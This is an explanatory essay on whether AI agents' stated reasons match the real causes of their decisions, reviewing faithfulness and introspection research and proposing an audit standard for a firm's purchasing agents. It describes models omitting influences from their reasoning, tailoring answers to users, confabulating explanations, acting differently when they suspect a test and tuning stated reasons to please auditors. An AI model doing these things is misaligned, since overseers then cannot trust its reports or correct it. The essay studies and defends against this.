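A chain of thought can mention a hint and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that faithful reasoning must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. They give the example of a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later step without noting the correction. The final answer is right, but the model can't have reached it by the steps it wrote down.

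Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and estimated that 217 of them treated the written reasoning as an account of what the model was doing. They want researchers to test that assumption each time. They acknowledge the criticism that hint experiments can exaggerate how often reasoning is unfaithful, but think any notable rate is dangerous.

Written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard tasks than on easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If this holds for the purchasing agents, their notes would be more informative about a complicated delivery schedule, which they have to work through step by step, than about an easy choice between two quotes.

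### Influences that arrive through tools

The hints in these experiments were part of the question, but purchasing agents would encounter most influences in the emails, notes and logs they open with software tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

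When a model's answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when evidence of the user's views came through a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material.

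Some of the apparent omissions may have been coincidences. Overall, the answers matched the user's views between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Each scenario appeared with each of two opposing views, so a model that took a side but ignored the evidence would match about half the time and have no influence to report. To reduce this problem, the researchers counted only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the evidence, but some coincidental matches could remain. A firm could get a clearer result by rerunning each case many times with and without the email it suspects of influencing the decision.

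### Giving a model known preferences

Morris and colleagues had to estimate how much weight people gave each attribute of a home, based on their choices. With a language model, researchers can set these weights themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options with five attributes, and assigned each character a random weight from −100 to 100 for every attribute. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo and might have a large positive weight for high ceilings and a large negative one for natural light. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

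The models learned the preferences well, and the weights implied by their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not see those choices. Later, the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports and tested them again on other characters. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights the models were using.

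| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the experiment, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights were random, so common sense does not explain these results. When the researchers asked versions of the models that had not learned the preferences the same questions, the correlations were close to zero (0.10 and −0.01). The last two rows matter most for an overseer because they show that practice also improved reports about preferences the experiment had not created.

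Plunkett and colleagues compare the models' scores after practice with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes. The people had not practiced with correct answers, so a fairer comparison uses the models' scores before practice. Those run from 0.40 to 0.54, below both the 0.80 for homes and the 0.57 that people averaged for films. The designs still differ, since people chose for themselves among options with nine attributes and the models chose for fictional characters among options with five. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

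The experiment does not show that the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model then retrieved without monitoring any decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes related experiments as evidence that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from introspection. The difference would matter to the director when a decision is unusual. A stored description such as "punctuality matters most" could be right about most of the agents' decisions but wrong about the one where price was the deciding factor.

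### Learning to choose before learning to explain

A model can also learn a preference well before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, at different points in training. Early on, the choices of the largest model (32 billion parameters) already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preference weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

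The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to make good choices but never learned to report accurately how they made them. Their reports tended to point the wrong way, and the researchers cannot explain why. Gemma 4, a model from a different family, learned to report accurately without the same delay. A firm that trains its agents on its own purchasing history should therefore check their explanations separately from their decisions, because agents that choose well may still misdescribe how they choose.

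Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to identify accurate reporting without reading the reports. They compared which of a model's trained parts mattered when it chose with which mattered when it explained its choice. The similarity between the two patterns, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), averaged 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. Scores in the two groups overlapped, so the measure cannot yet establish whether a particular model is reliable. Some models reported accurately even though their two patterns had little in common. The researchers suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", in which case their accurate reports would be like the lucky guess Bortolotti describes.

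### Looking inside the model

In the best-known case of a language model giving a false explanation of its own answer, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the answer's size, and another determined that its last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

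The model gave the most plausible account of how anybody adds two numbers, which is the mistake Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict in a person. It learned to explain addition from people's writing, but nothing in that writing described the method it had developed. This example is one sum by one older model, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

Researchers can check a trace like this by interfering with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal activity associated with Texas appeared before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a counterfactual test of a single step inside a decision,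 which would be impossible with a human manager. But the researchers had to build a more readable substitute for the model and then spend a lot of effort on each question.

Anthropic has since developed a faster method that describes a model's internal activity in English. It uses two modified copies of the model, one that turns a snapshot of the activity into a few short phrases and another that tries to rebuild the snapshot from those phrases. Both are trained to make the rebuilt snapshot match the original. Versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recover about 60% to 80% of the variation between snapshots.

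Šekrst and Geld object that a phrase can be good enough to rebuild the snapshot without describing it accurately. In the same way, a shelf number leads a librarian to the right book but doesn't describe what is in it. Suppose the method produces the phrase "the model believes this is a test". The underlying activity might reflect only that the prompt looks artificial. Making the prompt look more realistic would affect the activity in the same way under either reading, so it wouldn't show which one is right.

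Anthropic accepts that the descriptions can be wrong and uses other methods to confirm them. But when an early version of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly changed languages, the descriptions indicated that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data. The purchasing director could use such a description as a lead, but would need to test it before relying on it.

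Evidence from inside a model can also be more accurate than what the model reports. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal activity and could detect the change with a simple statistical tool, even when the model's reports of the change were unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues trained a program to use internal traces to find where written reasoning stops being faithful (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, 2026). A firm that rents its agents from an AI developer usually can't run either test itself.

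### Predicting the next answer

Another test asks whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 people predict its answers. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some of that extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but it is still a bad sign if explanations make people much more confident and hardly any more accurate.

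The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 would apply again. They could also mislead people. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth also had other language models make the predictions, and the explanations helped the models more than they had helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

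Two other studies reached different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped to predict the behavior of every model it tested, and that they contained information an outside observer could not have supplied. The models therefore passed a version of the observer comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for two Qwen models, one with 397 billion parameters. Training these models to explain themselves made their explanations more specific and confident, but the explanations were often wrong. They helped weak models predict the Qwen models' behavior but misled strong models.

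The type of decision may account for the disagreement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used tasks such as classifying patients in a heart disease dataset, while *Would this change your answer?* looked at mistakes and odd behavior in open-ended conversations. People also report what they deliberately weighed better than what they failed to notice. The director is most likely to ask for an explanation when the agents have done something strange, and their explanations may be less reliable in those cases.

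### Asking what would have changed the decision

The director could instead ask the agents what change to the file would have saved the supplier, then make that change and rerun the decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models this way. In one task, each model judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers then asked it to edit the review just enough to change its own verdict, and had it judge the edited review.

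The share of edits that changed the verdict rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, so a model with 64 billion parameters would score about 36 points higher than one with 8 billion. Keeping the original verdict and the request for an edit in a single conversation often raised this share too. Asking the model to name its key reasons first made the edits look more sensible to people but less likely to change the verdict.

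An edit can pass this test by adding a new reason instead of removing the old one. The agents might have kept the bracket supplier if it had halved its price, but that wouldn't show that they dropped it for being expensive. The smallest change that reverses the decision is usually the most informative. If the agents' explanation is that they would have kept the supplier if it had delivered 95% of orders on time, the firm can try 95%, then 90% and 85%.

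### What a firm can do with agents but not with managers

AI agents can decide the same case again from a saved file with no memory of the first time, which a human manager cannot do. Suppose the firm reruns the bracket decision 100 times and the agents drop the supplier in 90 of them. When the firm changes the late deliveries to punctual ones, they drop it in 88 of 100 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. When it leaves the deliveries late but moves the supplier from the bottom of the list to the top, they drop it in only 35. Position then changed the probability by 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, while lateness changed it by about 0.02, so the lateness that the agents gave as their reason is almost certainly not what mattered.

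Unlike an experiment that compares groups of managers, the rerun tests the same agents on the same case, so it comes much closer to explaining the decision the director asked about. It still shows only how the agents tend to decide, because the original decision was a single run.

To repeat a decision exactly, the firm has to save everything the agents were given, including their instructions and whatever their tools returned, and record which version of the model they used. If the agents looked up a rival's price on a website, a rerun next month may find a different price. The test also becomes impossible if the developer withdraws that version of the model.

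Reruns can mislead if the agents behave differently when they suspect a test. Gema and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in fewer than 5% of most models' responses, but in up to 14% of those from Kimi K2.6 in one condition. A rerun of a real purchasing file should look more natural than an invented scenario, as long as the firm changes only one detail.

None of the studies described here tested the strongest models available in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may explain themselves better, since size helped in the experiments by Kalyvas and Atkinson. But Young found no clear link between size and faithful reasoning, and the gap for evidence from tools remained in models as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Newer models may also just be more persuasive. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models, including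 Claude Fable 5, to match three exam answers to writers of different ages, and then told them the correct answers. DeepSeek V4 attributed its mistakes to stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. This may well have been correct, but DeepSeek V4 was also the least accurate and most confident of the six. The study used only three texts, but it suggests that an articulate admission of error does not mean a model's next judgment will be better.

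### When one agent explains another's decision

In all of these experiments, a model explained its own answers, but the firm's reporting agent has to explain what the buying agent did. Plunkett's experiment is partly relevant, because the models described their preferences in conversations where they could not see the choices they had made. A reporting agent that runs on the same model as the buying agent might likewise be able to describe the buying agent's general tendencies, but it would need to be shown the file to report what was in it that day. If the two agents run on different models, even those tendencies may be harder to report. Plunkett and colleagues cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which trained models predicted their own responses better than other models could.

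The planted-hint test would work on a whole team. The firm could put an email praising a rival supplier in the buying agent's inbox, rerun the decision with and without it, and see whether the reporting agent mentions it in the cases where it changed the outcome. The information could get lost at three points: the buying agent's reasoning might omit the email, its notes might omit what the reasoning included, and the report might omit what was in the notes. If each step independently preserved it 70% of the time, the director would hear about the email in only

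0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34,

or about a third of the cases. Reading the buying agent's reasoning directly would avoid the last two losses and raise the figure to 70%.

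## Writing and applying a standard that can be met

No test can identify every cause of an AI agent's decision, so if the firm demanded the whole truth from the purchasing department, nobody could check whether it had complied. The firm can instead build a standard from smaller requirements that the director or an auditor can check. A draft might have seven clauses.

| Clause | What it requires | Compared with a demand for true reasons | Compared with what people must do |
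|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The agents write down their reasons before they act | Weaker | Similar to the rule for US agencies |
| Justification | The reasons would make the decision a good one | Weaker | Similar |
| Honesty | The agents give no reason they know is false | Weaker | Similar |
| Difference | Changing a stated factor changes the decision | Close to it | Stricter |
| Hidden factors | Changing a forbidden or unmentioned factor does not | Close to it, for the factors tested | Stricter |
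| Consistency | Later decisions follow the stated reasons | Weaker | Similar to what lawyers expect of courts |
| Unknown cause | The agents may answer that they don't know | Weaker | More lenient than some rules |

The two clauses are marked "stricter" because of how the firm would check them. Regulation B already requires human loan officers to name the factors they actually used, but it doesn't require them to decide the same case again with one factor changed.

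### What the agents write down

The record clause replaces the account that the agents would otherwise put together when asked. Human staff can often explain a decision from memory, so a firm can wait for a complaint before spending time on an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions. The firm must therefore choose in advance what to keep, and it should keep both the agents' reasons and the file they worked from.

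Writing reasons down may also improve the decisions. Deeks (2020) argues that inside government it improves decisions and constrains officials, even when the reasons stay secret. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe a similar expectation that giving written reasons makes judges deliberate more and follow legal rules more closely. Neither claim concerns AI agents, so the firm should not count on this benefit.

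A strict version of the clause would sometimes give silly results. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that US courts were wrong to make their rule about contemporaneous reasons absolute, because later reasons are sometimes sensible. It also argues that courts have responded by "cheating" on the rule. Suppose the agents drop the bracket supplier for late deliveries, and a week later the firm discovers that the supplier forged its safety certificates. The firm shouldn't have to take the supplier back because the original record doesn't mention forgery. The clause can let the firm rely on a later reason, as long as that reason is recorded with its own date and nobody presents it as the cause of the original decision.

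The justification clause drops the requirement that a stated reason be an actual cause. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, similarly proposes requiring public officials to give reasons that free and equal citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. In the purchasing department, the director, the dropped supplier and its rivals should all be able to accept the reason as fair grounds, even if the supplier dislikes the result. A reason such as "more than 10% of your orders came late" would pass this test, unlike "you were last on our list."

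This is roughly what the public gets from judges. Schauer writes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that judicial opinions largely provide legal support for outcomes that judges may have reached on other grounds. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a demand for presentable reasons may lead people to discard the best solution for a worse one that is easier to defend. For example, the agents might detect from many small signs that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, but keep using the supplier because they can't cite anything that would convince the director.

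The honesty clause requires only that the agents avoid pretexts, not that they be right about what caused their decisions. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) defends nearly the same rule for judges. They must state at least one reason they believe is enough to justify the decision, and must not assert any reason they don't believe is enough. They need not reveal everything. For example, a judge who thinks either of two grounds would settle a case may write an opinion that mentions only the one the rest of the panel accepts.

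Schwartzman argues that judges are more likely to give a good justification when they believe it, and that nobody can challenge a reason the judge hides. One objection is that a sincerity requirement would stop judges from compromising, so courts would produce more separate opinions and less stable law. Schwartzman finds little evidence for this. The opposite objection is that the requirement is too lax, because judges should have to give the reason they think best.

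Someone can also mislead without saying anything false. Schwartzman cites the story of Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied "Not far away" and rowed past them. The honesty clause does not catch confabulation either, because people who confabulate believe what they say.

An auditor can look for notes that contradict the agents' answers, and can also compare what the agents told different people. The Regulatory Review's *Rejecting Two-Faced Explanations by Agencies* (2021) describes a related proposal by the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, who argues that two recent US Supreme Court decisions implicitly require government agencies to give the public and the courts consistent reasons. If the purchasing agents cite late deliveries to the director but budget cuts to the supplier, the auditor should find out why.

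### What reruns have to confirm

The difference clause replaces a full account of what happened inside the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An auditor can investigate all three by changing the inputs and watching the output, without looking inside the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to the one for people. The difference clause is stricter than the standard for people, because a manager doesn't have to prove by experiment that lateness mattered.

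This clause comes close to requiring true reasons, but reruns show only how the agents tend to decide. Reruns can also miss a true reason when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, so the auditor should change such causes together as well as one at a time.

The clause on hidden factors replaces a complete list of causes with a list of factors the firm has decided to test. Some of these are forbidden, such as the nationality of a supplier's owner, and others are merely irrelevant, such as where a supplier appears in the list of suppliers.

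List order is worth testing because it affects many AI buyers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) had language models choose between two closely matched products, and the models favored whichever one they saw first. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated online shop, and order influenced most of them when the products were otherwise well matched. The study also had 30 people choose between products from the shop. Order changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points, which could have been chance.

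Forbidden factors are harder to test for because an AI system can often infer them from other data. A supplier's address and the names on its invoices may reveal the owner's nationality even if the firm deletes the nationality from the file. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that testers need access to the sensitive information. The firm would have to record each owner's nationality, keep it from the agents and use it only for testing.

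The firm also has to decide how large an effect it will tolerate. For a forbidden factor, the limit should be as close to zero as the tests can detect. For an irrelevant one, it may help to express the effect in money. Buecheler and colleagues attached a sales message to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time:

price-equivalent = smallest price increase at which P(choose the product) ≤ 1/2.

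Across six versions of the experiment, the price increase needed to cancel the message's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The choice rates didn't show this difference, because all six were at least 95% when the prices were equal. If moving up the list helped a supplier as much as cutting its price by 10%, the director would probably want to know.

No firm can test every factor, and testing many produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 factors that have no effect, using a 95% interval for each, about one (20 × 0.05) will appear to matter by chance. The auditor should therefore retest any surprising result on new decisions before acting on it.

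### Later decisions and unknown causes

The consistency clause checks the agents' reasons against what they do next. Schauer explains that a reason can commit someone to later decisions because it is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry it on other days with the same forecast. Schauer compares a court that gives a reason to someone who makes a promise, because other people will reasonably rely on what the court has said.

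Commitments also reduce flexibility, since nobody can foresee every case a reason will cover. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce property agreements that excluded people by race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's action when the state enforces it. Schauer points out that the Court was later unwilling to apply this reason to every will, contract or trespass case in which someone had discriminated.

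The purchasing agents would face similar problems. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that truly identical cases are rare, and that better grounds for following earlier decisions include stability, predictability and constraint on decision-makers. The clause should therefore let the agents depart from an earlier reason if they record what is different this time. Because they could nearly always find some difference, the auditor should count the departures. Even if the agents were perfectly consistent, the clause would be weaker than a requirement to give true reasons, because an agent could give a false reason for one decision and then actually decide the next hundred on that basis.

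The last clause lets the agents answer that the cause is unknown. A rule that demanded a reason every time would encourage them to make one up, much as the choice blindness experiments got people to explain choices they had not made. The clause is more lenient than Regulation B, which doesn't let a lender refuse credit and say it doesn't know why.

Agents might answer "unknown" to avoid awkward questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that when information is missing in a lawsuit, courts can draw conclusions against the party that could have provided it, or hold a party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. The firm could similarly accept "unknown" only when the agents have kept full records and reruns have found no clear cause. It should also track how often they give that answer for each type of decision. If they give it for 3% of routine orders but 30% of cancelled contracts, the auditor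 should look closely at the cancellations.

### Testing the department's reasons

Suppose the agents dropped 600 suppliers last year, including the bracket supplier, and each time gave late deliveries as the only reason. The firm kept the files. An auditor randomly divides the decisions into three groups of 200 and reruns each decision once. In the first group, the auditor changes the late deliveries to punctual ones. In the second, the auditor moves the supplier to a different place in the list, and in the third, changes nothing.

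| Change to the file | Decisions that flipped from "drop" to "keep" | Share | Excess over no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 200 | 5% | |
| Punctual deliveries | 150 of 200 | 75% | 70 points |
| Different place in the list | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10 points |

The auditor needs the unchanged files because the agents sometimes decide differently for no visible reason. Without those files, the auditor would have attributed all 30 flips in the list-order group to list order, when about 10 would probably have happened anyway.

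The excess for list order is only an estimate, because another random sample would give a slightly different figure. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.030.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.030 ≈ 0.04 to 0.16.

So list order changed the outcome in roughly 4 to 16 more decisions per 100 than chance would explain. The same calculation for late deliveries gives 63 to 77. The stated reason is therefore a real cause but not the only one.

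The department meets the difference clause overall. But in 50 of the 200 files with punctual deliveries, the agents dropped the supplier anyway. Something else, perhaps a high price or complaints about quality, was apparently enough to make them do so, and they should have mentioned it.

If the firm set a limit of, say, 2 points for list order, the department fails the clause on hidden factors, because even the low end of the interval is above that. The firm should set the limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the department meets. Across 600 suppliers, a 10-point effect means that about 60 might have kept their contracts if they had been listed in a different place. The agents couldn't solve the problem by admitting that order mattered, because a supplier's place in a list doesn't justify ending its contract.

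Telling the agents to ignore the order may not work either. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the effect of an instruction to disregard a product's position varied between agents and didn't eliminate the bias. Shuffling the list would stop the same suppliers from always losing out, but luck would still decide some contracts. A better remedy is to run each decision with the list in several orders and send it to a person if the answer changes. The auditor should then repeat the test with new files.

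### Can readers predict the next decision?

The reruns show whether late deliveries matter, but not whether the agents' explanations help people predict what the agents will do. To test this, the auditor recruits two groups of readers. Both study the same past decisions, but only one group sees the agents' reasons. Each group then predicts its own random set of 100 new decisions. The group that saw the reasons gets 84 right, and the other gets 70.

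The reasons seem to help, though the 95% interval for the 14-point difference is wide, from about 2.5 to 25.5 points. The score of 70 may also be unimpressive. If the agents keep 70% of the suppliers they review, someone who knows nothing about them can get 70 right by always guessing "keep". The 14-point gain from the reasons would then equal nearly half of the 30 decisions that this guess gets wrong.

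The choice of cases can affect the result. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people's accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 points after they read GPT-4's explanations, depending on how the researchers produced the follow-up questions. When a follow-up nearly repeated the original question, many people were already right, so the explanation could improve their accuracy only a little. The auditor should therefore report results for close decisions separately from those for easy ones. Using an AI model in place of human readers would be cheaper, but Hong and Roth's AI judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

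A reason can help readers predict decisions correctly and still be false. Suppose the agents actually go by a supplier's postcode, and suppliers in certain areas tend to deliver late. Readers who believe the agents go by lateness will predict most decisions correctly. The reruns would expose the mistake, because changing the delivery record would have little effect on the decisions.

### How the standard can fail

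Agents that know what an auditor looks for may change their stated reasons to please the auditor without changing their decisions. The firm can check for this by running the same 100 files twice, first telling the agents that the auditor cares most about punctuality, and then that the auditor cares most about price. If the agents drop the same suppliers both times but cite lateness in 80 records the first time and 30 the second, the records are a poor guide to why the agents made those decisions.

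Explanations can also become tuned to the test. If every audit changes the delivery record and the list order, whoever trains or instructs the agents will concentrate on those two factors. The department will keep scoring well on them but do worse when an auditor tries something new, such as rewording a supplier's emails. The auditor should keep some of the factors secret and replace them regularly. The agents could also pass the difference clause by always citing only one safe factor, such as late deliveries. An auditor could detect this because the explanations would hardly improve readers' predictions.

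A more serious problem is that the agents may behave differently when they suspect a test. An auditor can look for signs of this by rerunning each unchanged file twice. If the two reruns almost always agree with each other but both contradict the original decision in 5% of cases, random variation is an unlikely explanation. Something about the reruns probably differs from ordinary work, though the cause could be a missing document rather than suspicion of a test.

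For list order, the firm can avoid this problem by shuffling the list in its real decisions and recording which order the agents saw, so there is no rerun for the agents to detect. It can't do the same with delivery records, because a supplier could lose its contract if the firm gave the agents false records in a real decision.

Reruns also can't fully reproduce a world that has changed. If rerunning unchanged files flips 5% of last month's decisions and 25% of last year's, the older reruns are probably no longer recreating the original decisions. Saving everything the agents saw helps, but some of it may depend on the factor the auditor wants to change. For example, the file may contain an email in which the bracket supplier apologizes for its late deliveries. If the auditor changes only the delivery log, the agents will see a punctual supplier apologizing for being late, and the auditor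 may learn little about how they would treat a supplier that was simply punctual. When the auditor can't construct a believable alternative, "unknown" may be the right answer.

Finally, good average results can hide one grave decision. Suppose that one of the 600 dropped suppliers was the only maker of a part for hospital ventilators, and that the agents dropped it because of its owner's nationality. This decision could change the overall rate by at most 1 in 600, or about 0.17 points, too little to notice in an interval 12 points wide. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that statistics about a system can't establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. They add that some subtle discrimination shows up only in statistics, so the firm needs to check both the statistics and individual decisions. It should pick out the grave decisions by their consequences, before looking at any test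 results, and examine each one separately.

### When to demand more

For a grave decision, the firm should demand the actual causes of that decision and delay it until it has them. The auditor would rerun the file many times, changing each stated factor and each forbidden one, and would read the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. The firm would no longer accept "unknown" as an answer. If nobody could establish the main causes, the decision would not take effect unless a person made it again on their own grounds.

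Testing before the decision takes effect also makes the reruns more reliable, because prices, websites and the model have had little time to change. If each rerun cost 50 cents, testing ten factors 200 times each would cost $1,000. Spending that much makes sense before ending a $2 million contract, but not before placing a $20 order for screws.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that society usually expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. They treat these conditions as matters of degree, so less suspicion is enough when the harm is serious and someone could put it right. By this test, the firm should demand more explanation when cancelling a contract would close a supplier's factory, or when the agents have dropped one supplier and kept another with an almost identical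 record.

Waiting for grounds for suspicion is riskier with AI agents than with people, because overseers don't yet know the agents' warning signs as well. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that some decision-makers should explain themselves even when nothing looks wrong. Their example is a corporate board, whose members may be tempted to benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense. The firm should likewise require an explanation for any decision that would weaken its control over the agents, such as deleting logs, choosing the software that monitors the agents, or signing a long contract that the director couldn't cancel. A mistake in one of these decisions could prevent the firm from discovering or correcting later mistakes.

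The firm can also relax the demand as a model gains experience. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors usually don't. The firm could apply the stronger demand to every contract that a new model proposes to end in its first few months, and later only to the largest ones.

Some urgent decisions can't wait for 2,000 reruns. If the agents think a supplier is sending fraudulent invoices, a delay could cost the firm a lot of money. The firm could let the agents suspend payments immediately, since it can reverse that step, but require the actual causes of their decision before they end the contract or accuse the supplier of fraud.
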